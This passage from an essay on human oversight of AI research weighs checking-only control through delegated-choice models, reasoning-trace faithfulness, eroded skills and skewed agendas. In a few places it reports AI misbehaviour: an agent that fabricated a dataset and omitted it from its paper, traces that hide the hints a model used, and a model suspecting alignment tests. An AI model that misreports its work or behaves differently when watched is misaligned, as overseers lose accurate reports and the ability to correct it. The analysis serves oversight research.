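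The best reply is that people can often work out the reasons afterwards, as they did when they found simpler refutations of ETH within days. Under Nickles's idea of discoverability, they can even take a different route from the AI system's. But this can be slow. Buckmaster says that Lean verified his and Alpöge's AI-generated Euler proof on August 22, and they then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. When they released it in September, he apologised for how badly it still read.

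For a theorem, a good reconstruction can give mathematicians all the understanding they want. But it can't show whether the AI system had learned from someone else's drafts, or what the system tried and discarded, which a checker needs to know to interpret a p-value. In the natural sciences, people can also settle on a plausible but wrong explanation, as Eulig's agents did with muons.

### Can reasoning traces show how an idea arose?

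Overseers could also read an AI model's reasoning trace. How much they would learn depends on whether the trace is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer, and on whether people can follow it.

Records of an AI system's work sometimes reveal things that its paper omits. In one of Luo and colleagues' runs, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset. According to its logs, it did this to speed up training or prototyping, but its paper didn't mention it.

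But a reasoning trace is more text from the same model, so it can also leave things out. Mo's doubts about agents' answers to questions apply to traces too. Researchers test the faithfulness of traces by giving a model a hint about the answer to a question and seeing whether the trace mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic found that reasoning models that used such hints usually didn't mention them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

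Subliminal learning is a further problem. Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass from one model to another through training on step-by-step mathematical reasoning, as well as on numbers. A person could read and agree with every line of that reasoning, yet miss a pattern that would change a model trained on it.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the traces people collect during tests may be a poor guide to how it reasons at other times.

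Even a faithful trace may be too long for a person to read. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes. At a minute per message, one person would need 45,000 hours, or more than twenty working years. In practice, other AI models would have to do most of the reading. In Luo and colleagues' study, the AI model checking the projects still passed 22% of the faulty ones when it had the logs and code.

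Traces are therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A trace that describes twenty discarded analyses is good evidence of a search, but if it describes only one, there may still have been others. Software that automatically logs every run would give firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on the model's own account. In the battery laboratory, such a log could show the chemists how many other recipes the AI system had simulated before proposing those fifty, though it wouldn't explain why the system had proposed them.

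## How much control does the power to refuse give?

Even if the chemists in the battery laboratory could check perfectly how good each recipe was, they could still choose only among the recipes the AI system gave them. The value of their power to refuse depends on what the system could have proposed instead.

Economists call this problem *delegated choice*. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) describe a *principal* who lets an *agent* with different preferences choose a project. The agent knows which projects are available. The principal can verify what the chosen project is like, but doesn't know what else the agent could have picked. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in an earlier draft with the same title that the question came from competition policy. A company that asks a regulator to approve a merger may have considered several others that the regulator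 never hears about. In checking-only oversight, the checker is the principal and the generator is the agent.

### Three ideas and a bar

Suppose a generator has up to three ideas each week and can propose one of them.

| Idea | Worth to the checker | Worth to the generator | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Half the time |
| B | 6 | 5 | Always |
| C | 3 | 9 | Always |

For an AI system, the generator's column could represent how strongly training has disposed the system to propose each idea, as long as the system also responds to what the checker accepts. The column doesn't have to describe anything the system wants.

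The checker can't see the list, but announces in advance how much an idea must be worth to pass. If the checker refuses an idea, both sides get nothing that week.

If the checker accepts anything useful, the generator proposes C every week and the checker gets 3. If the checker accepts only ideas worth at least 5, the generator proposes B every week, because C no longer passes and it would rather have B accepted than A. The checker then gets 6. If the minimum is 8, only A passes, so the checker gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. A checker who could see the whole list would take A whenever it was available and B when it wasn't, for an average of 8.

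The power to refuse doubles what the checker gets here. But it can't recover the remaining 2, because under the best bar the generator never proposes A. The checker's records would contain only good ideas that had all passed.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that a principal should generally refuse some projects that would do good, as C would. This is the best rule whenever the agent sometimes has a choice of projects. The principal loses almost nothing by refusing a project that is barely worth accepting, and the refusal may lead the agent to propose a much better one.

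They also show that the bar should usually rise when the agent has more projects to choose from. In one of their examples, a project's worth to the principal is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and its worth to the agent, u, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent has μ projects on average (the number follows a Poisson distribution), and the principal cares only about her own payoff. She should then accept a project only if its worth to her is at least

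μu / (4 + μu)

The bar for the projects the agent likes most (u = 1) is about 0.33 if the agent has two projects on average, 0.93 if it has fifty and 0.996 if it has a thousand. An AI system can consider thousands of ideas before it proposes one, so a bar that suits a human colleague may be far too low for an AI.

A bar only works if the checker rejects everything below it. Suppose the generator proposes C and claims to have nothing else. Accepting C then looks better than getting nothing, but once the generator learns that the checker will give in, it has no reason to propose B again.

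The checker could instead demand the whole list. This would work if the generator always had exactly three ideas, because the checker could refuse everything until it had seen all three. But A is available only half the time, so the checker can't tell a generator that hides A from one that doesn't have it. Armstrong and Vickers add that an agent may be able to invent extra projects to fill out a list. A language model can do this very easily.

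### How much a bar can guarantee

In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) calculate how much a principal can lose by delegating. In their main model, the agent draws n ideas independently from the same pool, sees all of them and proposes one. However much the agent's preferences differ from hers, the principal can set a threshold for accepting ideas that gives her, on average, at least half of what she would get by choosing the best of the n ideas herself.

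The bar is the median of M, where M is the worth of the best of the n ideas. Call this median T and ignore ties. Half the time, at least one idea clears the bar and the principal gets at least T, which adds T/2 to her average. She also gets any excess over T. When only one idea clears the bar, the agent has to propose that one, and for any given idea the chance that all the others fall short is at least a half. Her average excess is therefore at least half of what she would get from the best idea, which comes to at least (E[M] − T)/2, where E[M] is the average of M. Adding the two amounts gives

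T/2 + (E[M] − T)/2 = E[M]/2

The proof comes from work on *prophet inequalities*, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one before seeing the next. A gambler who takes the first prize that clears a well-chosen bar gets, on average, at least half as much as a prophet who knows every prize in advance. If we rank the agent's ideas from its most to least favourite, the agent proposes the first one that clears the bar, just as the gambler does with prizes.

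With ideas A, B and C, half of the ideal 8 is 4, and the bar of 5 gives the principal more than that. The guarantee rises from half to about 63% if an idea's worth to the agent is unrelated to its worth to the principal. If the principal can also see how much the agent values the idea it proposes, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as n grows.

This guarantee is reassuring, but it is relative to the best idea the agent *found*. If the agent searched where no idea was worth much to the principal, she is guaranteed only half of that small value.

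### Several proposals and costly checks

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's principal needs to know how likely good ideas are. Guo and Shmaya (2023) drop this assumption in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*. They define the principal's *regret* as the value of the best available project minus what she gets on average, and look for the rule that minimizes the largest possible regret.

Suppose the agent's favourite project is worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal. If she always accepts it, the agent will propose it even when another project is worth 1 to her and nothing to the agent, and her regret is 1/2. If she always refuses it, her regret is also 1/2 when it is the only project available. When the agent can propose only one project, no rule can guarantee that her regret stays below 1/2.

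Letting the agent propose several projects helps if the principal also leaves some of her decisions to chance. When the agent proposes only its favourite, she accepts it with probability 1/2. When the agent proposes both projects, she tosses a coin to choose between them. The agent gets 1/2 on average in both cases, so it gains nothing by hiding the project that is better for her. The principal's regret falls to 1/4. Guo and Shmaya prove that no rule has a lower worst-case regret, and that the principal never needs more than two proposals to achieve this minimum.

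The same method helps a little with A, B and C. The checker could promise to accept B if the generator proposes B and C, and to toss a coin between A and C if it proposes all three. The generator gets 5 on average either way, so it has no reason to hide A. The checker gets 6.5 on average when A is available and 6 when it isn't, or 6.25 overall. Armstrong and Vickers doubt that people could commit to random decisions, but a laboratory could program an automated check to make them.

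The principal must also be free to reject everything. If she had to choose something from the agent's list, the agent would list only its favourite.

All these results assume that the principal can see what a proposed idea is worth without paying to find out. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the agent can lie about an idea's worth, and the principal must pay for each inspection. If she ignores the agent and inspects ideas herself, she can do far worse than the best rule, for example when only one of a great many ideas is any good and the agent knows which. She can also do far worse if she always inspects the agent's proposal, because inspection may cost so much that she should accept an idea untested. But if consulting the agent is free, she can get at least a third of what the best rule would give her by working out in advance whether inspecting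 the agent's proposal or ignoring the agent would give her more on average, and then doing that.

But even the best rule may give her far less than she would get if she could see everything. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a guide to this literature by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), notes that when inspection takes resources, no rule can guarantee her a fixed fraction of that amount.

### Which assumptions fail for AI generators

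These are theorems about idealised agents, and none of the papers tests an AI system. Some of their assumptions look doubtful for AI generators.

To set Kleinberg and Kleinberg's bar, the checker has to know how many ideas the generator considered and how good such ideas usually are. A laboratory could log the number of ideas, which Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest matters more than knowing how much the agent values its proposal. The quality of the ideas is harder to know, especially since it may change with every new model. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that without this knowledge, no rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of the ideal when there is only one agent. A bar of 5 yields nothing if every idea is worth less than 5, and it may yield only 5 when the generator has an idea worth 5,000. Researchers have designed rules for learning how good ideas usually are from repeated proposals, but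 in practice the checker would be learning from ideas that the generator chose to propose.

A more serious problem is that in these models chance decides which ideas the agent finds. An AI system's training influences which ideas it finds, so it may never find the ones that would serve the checker best, and the checker can't get it to propose those by changing the bar for acceptance. Philosophers have a similar worry about hypotheses that no scientist has considered.

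The bar also has to affect what the generator proposes. Refusing C helps the checker because the generator then switches to B. An AI system that has no information about the bar, and hasn't learned from earlier refusals, might keep proposing C, leaving the checker without an idea to accept. Developers could train the system on the checker's decisions, but that would also reward it for finding wrong ideas that pass.

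In other ways AI generators may be easier to deal with than the agents in these models. Those agents hide whatever they would rather not do, but an AI system may have no tendency to do so. People can also run an AI system again with different instructions, which they can't do with a company that wants to merge.

### What happens after a refusal

The power to refuse gives people less control when refusing leaves them with something bad. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyse officials who propose a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the officials don't control. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend 100 on schools and dislikes spending too much as strongly as spending too little. If the fallback is 80, officials who want the largest possible budget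 can get 120. If the fallback is zero, they can get 200, because the voter finds that no worse than spending nothing. A rule change in Oregon later provided a test. According to Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal in *The twilight of the setter?*, the fallback for a school district was often zero or very low before 1987. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, which sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback.

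For a laboratory, the fallback is whatever its staff can do without the AI system. Suppose the checker could produce an idea worth 4 in any week. A bar of 8 would then yield 10 when A was available and 4 when it wasn't. The average of 7 is better than the 6 from a bar of 5, so the checker would do better to hold out for A.

Gan and Li (2026) find the same pattern in *Screening for Choice Sets*, where the agent decides which options to disclose. Even a principal who knows which options the agent is hiding can't choose them until the agent discloses them. She can only threaten to choose whichever of her own options is worst for the agent. Gan and Li prove that she does better when she has more options of her own.

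When people only check the AI's ideas, they propose none of their own. If the chemists reject all fifty recipes, they may have to keep using last year's electrolyte, and a funder waiting for results may press them to accept one.

### Is refusal meaningful human control?

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people argued that having a person approve each strike isn't enough. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and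 how it may affect the world, and to recognise that others may hold them responsible for the outcome.

One way to test tracking is to change people's reasons and see whether the outcome changes. If the chemists learn that a recipe contains a poison, they can refuse it, so the outcome changes. But suppose idea A doubles in value to the checker, to 20. With a bar of 5, the generator still proposes B, so the outcome stays the same. Raising the bar to 8 would now yield 10 on average, but the checker would have no reason to raise it without knowing that ideas like A exist. Similarly, the chemists can refuse every lithium recipe for a year and still never see a sodium one. Checking-only oversight tracks people's objections to what the system proposes much better than it tracks what they want instead.

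A chemist who accepts recipe 31 may well satisfy the tracing condition for that recipe. She knows what the tests covered and what could happen if the electrolyte failed. The condition requires her to understand what the AI system can do, but not how it came up with the recipe.

It is harder to find someone who meets the condition for a whole year of lithium recipes. The chemists approved each recipe but never decided to work on lithium, and the engineers who trained the system may not have known which batteries it would propose most often. A laboratory director could take responsibility for the pattern if she understood what the system tends to propose, but she couldn't learn that by looking at recipes one at a time.

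Public funders accept or reject proposals without controlling what scientists think of, but they usually hear from many applicants with different interests and can announce what research they want. A checker who relies on one AI system, and only accepts or rejects its ideas, has neither advantage, so the example of public funders doesn't show that these conditions are too strict.

### Losing the skill to intervene

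People who only check may also become worse at stepping in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task can make its human operators both more important and less capable. The machine does the routine work, and the operators watch for rare but serious failures. When a failure happens, they have to intervene without the skills that routine work would have maintained.

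*Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands in labs* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies this to automated laboratories. Experienced scientists can draw on years of manual work, which taught them, for example, how a pipette feels when something is wrong. Younger scientists who start out in automated laboratories may never learn this, and older ones may forget it. Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry that people will then fail to recognise systematic errors until it is too late.

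Their main example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. In 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, with a success rate of 71%. Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new, and that many of the claims came from mistakes in analysis or interpretation. *Nature* eventually published a correction.

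The case shows how much a field depends on people who can recognise a bad result, but it isn't evidence that automation has already eroded their skills, since Palgrave and Schoop evidently still had theirs. Leonel da Silva and colleagues don't measure any loss of skill, and they also praise what appears to be the same 2023 paper as an example of people and AI working well together. Their prediction about younger scientists is plausible, but for now it is based mostly on an analogy with other kinds of automation.

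The analogy is also imperfect because Bainbridge's operators watch a machine that seldom fails, whereas the chemists judge fifty recipes every week. With that regular practice, they might stay good at judging recipes while losing the ability to invent them.

Even so, they would lose some control, because their fallback would get worse. If the checker in the example can now come up only with ideas worth 1 rather than 4, a bar of 8 yields 5.5 instead of 7. A bar of 5 is then the better choice again, so the generator stops proposing A. The checker judges ideas as well as before, but it now does worse by refusing B than by accepting it.

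### Can trust replace verification?

Perhaps people don't have to check every idea if they have good reason to trust the generator. If the generator ranked A, B and C the same way the checker does, the checker could accept everything and get the full 8, which the checker can't get by setting a bar.

Economists call the general pattern the *ally principle*: a principal should give more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. In *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) prove a version of it for two projects, where the agent can make a project look worse than it is but not better. The principal should set a lower bar when the two sides' payoffs are more strongly correlated. But Armstrong and Vickers mention an earlier model in which the principal should sometimes give a better-aligned agent less freedom.

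Like Mo, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks scientists can trust their colleagues because researchers are accountable to one another, in a way that AI systems are not. She concludes in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that people can rely on AI systems only as they rely on instruments, so it matters that nobody can see how the systems work.

One reply is that trust doesn't require the delegate to be morally responsible. No set of rules settles every case, so anyone who delegates difficult work has to leave some decisions to the delegate, as governments do with the officials who apply their regulations. On this view, people can reasonably leave such decisions to an AI system if it handles cases its instructions don't cover, behaves predictably in unusual ones, and lets people correct it. They wouldn't need to understand its reasoning or verify every result.

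The reply seems right about moral responsibility, since people sensibly trust thermometers, which have none. But someone still has to find out whether the system is predictable and whether people can correct it. Trust of this kind therefore moves verification from the ideas to the system that generates them, which could save a great deal of work if good tests of such systems existed. The current tests are hard to interpret because the newest models often classify their situation as a possible test.

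A long record of accepted ideas isn't enough either. Suppose the generator that hides A proposes B every week, and the checker accepts it every time. If the checker knows that A is available half the time, they can detect the hiding after twenty weeks, because an honest generator would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going that long without proposing A. But a checker who has never heard of A will see twenty good ideas and no mistake to correct.

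## Can every result be sound and the research agenda still be skewed?

A run of twenty good ideas can keep people from noticing that the generator never proposed a better one, and the same can happen across a whole field. A *research agenda* is the set of questions and approaches that a group works on, and how much effort it gives to each. Every result the group accepts could be true even if its agenda leaves out what its funders or the public most wanted to find out.

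### A true claim may not have been worth testing

The battery chemists' reading for recipe 31 depends on the recipe and the equipment. It would be the same if the funder wanted sodium batteries, if another laboratory had already published the result, or if nobody planned to use the recipe. But those facts affect whether the recipe was worth measuring, and so does what else the chemists could have measured that week.

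A more accurate check doesn't fix a skewed agenda. Suppose one AI system proposes fifty true claims about slight variations on a lithium salt, and another proposes fifty true claims, one of which leads to a new kind of battery. A check that never made a mistake would pass every claim from both systems.

Judging proposals one at a time can produce a poor research agenda, even if the checker also asks whether each one is worth pursuing. Suppose ten laboratories want to make a cheap battery and can choose between two approaches. One has a 60% chance of working and the other has a 40% chance, independently. Five laboratories are enough to give either approach its full chance. Each laboratory, considered alone, should choose the approach with better odds, but if all ten do so, the chance of success is 60%. If they split evenly, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%. A checker who approved the likelier approach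 ten times would be right about every proposal but would leave the field with the lower chance of success. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made an argument of this kind in 1990.

### What makes an idea worth pursuing?

Laudan introduced the context of pursuit in 1977 to deal with a puzzle about new theories. Scientists should accept the theory with the best support, but a new theory nearly always has less support than its established rivals. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new one could catch up. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer (2026) calls this the problem of innovation.

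Laudan's solution was to use different standards for accepting a theory and working on it. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but they can reasonably pursue the one that is solving new problems fastest. His example is John Dalton's atomic theory. The established theory, that elements bond more readily with some elements than with others, had gathered support for a century. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists many relative weights to measure.

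Fischer points out that a brand-new theory has no rate of progress to measure, so the criterion can't explain why anyone starts work on it. Past progress may also be a poor guide to the future, and the rate depends on the period measured. Particle physicists have not conclusively discovered a new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, but their record over the past century is excellent.

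Another objection, which matters more for AI-led research, is that how fast a theory progresses depends partly on how many people work on it. A theory can therefore look unpromising merely because it is neglected. If an AI system proposes mostly lithium recipes, lithium research will advance faster than sodium research, and Laudan's criterion will then favour more lithium research.

Other criteria give more weight to what a theory could lead to. Laurie Anne Whitt counts a good analogy in a theory's favour. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, for example, gave physicists quantities to work out. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer judge a theory by how coherent and explanatory it could eventually become. By this standard, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was worth pursuing in the early twentieth century because a single idea could explain why different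 continents have matching fossils and coastlines. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, suggest that competent scientists should weigh the virtues an idea is likely to have, such as simplicity and explanatory power, and check that they weigh them the same way in other cases.

Many of these proposals fit an older idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who noted that testing is expensive and that there are far more hypotheses than anyone can test. Fischer writes the idea as

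worth of pursuing a project = expected gain in knowledge − cost

He warns that people can seldom calculate this, because they would have to measure knowledge and cost in the same units and know every possible outcome and its probability. The formula is still useful for easy comparisons, such as two projects with the same expected gain but different costs. But it leaves out goals other than knowledge, such as the funder's goal of developing sodium batteries.

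*Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017) applies Peirce's standard to how people come up with hypotheses as well as to how they choose between them. By this standard, a good method of generating hypotheses produces ones worth pursuing, so an AI system could be bad at generating hypotheses even if everything it proposed were true.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that people can apply any such standard to research without a practical deadline. He cites studies that compare reviewers' scores with how well the research later did. In his reading, the scores predict later success to some extent for about five years and not at all after that. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too, since a field that stops building experiments also stops training people to run them. But he agrees that the results of basic research are harder to foresee.

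If Shaw is even partly right, people will often be unable to tell whether an agenda is good. But they can detect some skews without forecasting. For example, the chemists can read the labels and see that all fifty recipes use lithium.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1989, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a related problem about explanations. Scientists often infer that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than the alternatives they have considered. Van Fraassen objected that the best explanation may only be the best of a bad lot, because all the hypotheses they have thought of could be false.

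In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts one of van Fraassen's examples. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and notices that some cheese has disappeared. She doesn't think of a mouse, and considers only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these three explanations, but it is very unlikely to be true.

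Van Fraassen seems to grant that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. In an influential reply, Peter Lipton argued that they could be good at this only if their background theories were mostly true. Those background theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking, so he concluded that scientists must also be fairly good at proposing true theories.

Dellsén answers that "good at ranking" could mean two things. It could mean that scientists rank theories according to the evidence they have, which they could do even if their background theories were badly wrong. Or it could mean that they rank theories by how close they are to the truth, which van Fraassen never granted. Dellsén seems right, and Lipton's reply would be weaker still for checking-only oversight. There, one party proposes and another ranks, so the chemists' skill at comparing recipes is no evidence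 that the AI system is good at coming up with them.

Davey gives a more useful reply in *There Are No Bad Lots*. He imagines waking up to a filthy kitchen and angrily blaming one roommate without considering the other. His conclusion is unjustified because he hasn't exercised due diligence. Davey proposes that people may infer the best explanation only if it is the best of all those *easily available* to them, including any they would think of after calming down or could get by asking a knowledgeable friend.

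This is a sensible standard, but people who only check ideas can't meet it themselves, because looking for other explanations is part of generating ideas, so they have to trust that the AI system has done it.

The bad lot problem doesn't affect every check. Whether recipe 31 conducts as well as predicted doesn't depend on the other 49 recipes. But deciding whether to spend next year on recipe 31 always involves comparing it with other ways to spend the year, and the options compared may all be poor.

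### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious theories that the evidence of their own day supported reasonably well. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing such theories too, because they are unlikely to be much more imaginative than the best of their predecessors.

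Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that a community can do better than its members. Even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than before, there are now far more of them and they share information much faster, so together they may miss less.

Stanford responds that the way science is organised has become more conservative. Before the mid-nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs with private money or patrons, and could study what they liked. Professional scientists depend on their colleagues' opinion of their work, and since the Second World War many have also needed reviewers to approve their projects in advance. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved the large bubble chamber he built to detect particles. In an experiment published in 2000, reviewers of made-up studies rated those of conventional treatments above those of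 unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong.

Stanford's evidence makes it plausible that peer review discourages unusual ideas, but it doesn't establish that scientists as a whole overlook more than they used to. The gentlemen who once did science were a small group with similar educations, and they must have had blind spots too.

AI systems could help with this problem because they can propose far more alternatives than people can. In October 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's models found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that people had missed since 1999. But Godfrey-Smith's reply depends on a community whose members think of different things. If thousands of laboratories get their ideas from three or four AI systems, the community is much less varied than it looks.

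### How sponsors can shift a field without faking anything

Research agendas went wrong long before AI. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models one way this happens, based on the tobacco industry's campaign to create doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. In the simulations, scientists compare a familiar option with a new one that is slightly better. They test the new option if they think it may be better, share their results and update their beliefs. Policymakers do no research and learn from what they read.

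A propagandist can mislead policymakers without inventing data. One method is to run many real studies and publish only those in which the new option did badly. Another is to publicise independent scientists' results that happen to support the wrong conclusion. In some simulations, policymakers became confident in the wrong answer while the scientists agreed on the right one.

Small studies make this easier. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%, and a company can pay for 1,000 patients. In a single study of all 1,000, the chance that the new treatment cures fewer than half is less than one in a thousand. If the company instead runs 100 studies of ten patients each, about 26 of them will have fewer than five cures. It can publish only those 26, and an auditor who examined them one by one would find nothing wrong.

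Industry can bias a field even without selective publishing. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue that industry money can do this without corrupting any individual scientist. Their explanation assumes that scientists use different methods, some of which tend to favour a company's product, and that the system rewards productive scientists. The company funds people whose methods already suit it. The money makes them more productive, so they gain influence and their methods spread. Holman and Bruner's simulations, which build on a model by Kevin Zollman, show that this can be enough to move an honest community towards the company's view.

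This could happen quickly. Suppose half of all laboratories use the company's favoured method, and the company's money lets them publish twice as many papers as the others. If new laboratories adopt methods in proportion to the papers they read, two-thirds of the next generation will use the favoured method, then four-fifths, then eight-ninths.

Holman and Bruner's historical example is a class of drugs that doctors gave to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. Early studies correctly found that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but did not test whether they prevented deaths. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths reported that 7.7% of patients taking either of two of these drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

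Holman and Bruner also warn that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. For instance, a public funder might reward the most productive scientists, some of whom are productive because the company paid them.

The sugar industry influenced which questions dental researchers asked. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) is based on 319 internal industry documents. The industry couldn't plausibly deny that sugar damages teeth, so it promoted ways to reduce the damage other than eating less sugar. It funded research on enzymes to break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against tooth decay. It also sent the National Institute of Dental Research a report on research priorities. The institute incorporated 78% of the report into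 its first call for proposals under the new National Caries Program, and left out research that could have harmed the industry.

The institute might have made similar choices anyway, because it is hard to persuade people to eat less sugar. But a referee who received a careful paper on plaque enzymes would have had no reason to reject it, and could not have learned from it which studies the programme had left out.

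### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The largest study of this question is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

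The team measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together, and comparing how widely samples of papers were spread. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range than papers that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data, so it speeds up established fields instead of opening new ones.

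The narrowing is small, and AI use may not be the cause, because scientists who use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their choice of topic. A narrower range of topics in AI papers also doesn't mean that science as a whole covers less, because those papers may add to research that people would have done anyway. Most of the papers predate AI systems that propose their own hypotheses.

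The difference in productivity may matter more in the long run. If scientists who use AI publish three times as much and new scientists copy successful ones, the process Holman and Bruner describe could spread data-rich topics through a field without any company paying for it. Hao and colleagues' figures are consistent with this but don't show that it is happening.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. After software removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were left. Yet experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated a selection of the AI ideas as more novel than ideas by human researchers, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. Someone who judged the AI ideas one at a time wouldn't have noticed how few distinct ones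 there were.

That model is now old, and better instructions might have produced more variety. But using several models may not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. These were general questions, so research ideas might vary more.

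### When is a narrow agenda a misaligned one?

A *misaligned agenda* systematically serves ends other than those of the people it is meant to serve, whether or not anyone intended this. How narrow or broad an agenda is doesn't determine whether it is misaligned. In a pandemic, the public might want thousands of biologists to stop their other work and study one virus. An agenda that covers a hundred topics can be misaligned if its funder wanted none of them.

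Showing that an agenda is misaligned therefore requires evidence that neither Hao and colleagues nor Si and colleagues collected. Researchers would need to find out what the intended beneficiaries wanted, preferably from a statement made before anyone saw the results, and compare it with where the effort went. They would also have to rule out innocent explanations. For example, the battery laboratory might work on lithium because sodium recipes keep failing in simulation, and the funder might agree with that choice after hearing the reason.

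To find out whether the AI system is responsible, the laboratory could give the same brief to human chemists and to other AI systems. It could also give the original system a second brief that states the preference for sodium. If the system then proposed good sodium recipes, the first brief was probably the problem. If it kept proposing lithium, or its sodium recipes were all obviously bad, the laboratory would have much stronger evidence that the system itself was skewing the agenda.

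### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

A skewed body of research can also mislead people about the question they asked. Bowkis and colleagues worry about papers that are sound but share an assumption. Those papers would be used in what they call an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that an AI system deliberately sabotages the research, because they think assessments could go wrong even without sabotage.

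An invented example shows how much difference a shared assumption can make. Suppose that before doing any research, people think a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They then receive ten papers, all reassuring. Each paper had a 90% chance of being reassuring if the system is safe and a 45% chance if it is unsafe, so a reassuring paper is twice as likely if the system is safe.

If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds that the system is safe. Ten papers raise the odds from 1:1 to 1,024:1, so the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%.

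Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and if it is, all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not the system is safe. The chance of getting ten reassuring papers is then

if the system is safe: 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414

if the system is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

The chance that the system is unsafe is 0.100 / (0.414 + 0.100), or about 20%. This is roughly 200 times the earlier figure, though the papers and their findings are the same.

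More papers of the same kind wouldn't help. With these numbers, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to a minimum of about 16% after five reassuring papers, then rises to about 32% after twenty. If the theory is true, about one paper in ten should be worrying even when the system is safe. A long run of only reassuring papers therefore suggests that the theory is false and that the papers would have been reassuring whether or not the system was safe.

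Testing the theory would help much more. If further work cut the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the chance that the system is unsafe would fall from about 20% to about 3%. But a checker who judges papers one at a time would accept an eleventh reassuring paper as readily as a test of the theory, if both were sound.

Real studies could share weaknesses for several reasons. Bowkis and colleagues mention that AI agents may have the same training and parameters, that human reviewers share biases, and that a field relies on common methods. Automated researchers may also converge on the same few approaches. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others may be visible only across a large group of papers, because no two of them seem connected. People could simplify the assessment by basing it on a few key papers, but if an AI agent picks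 the papers, they have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Supervising the direction of research

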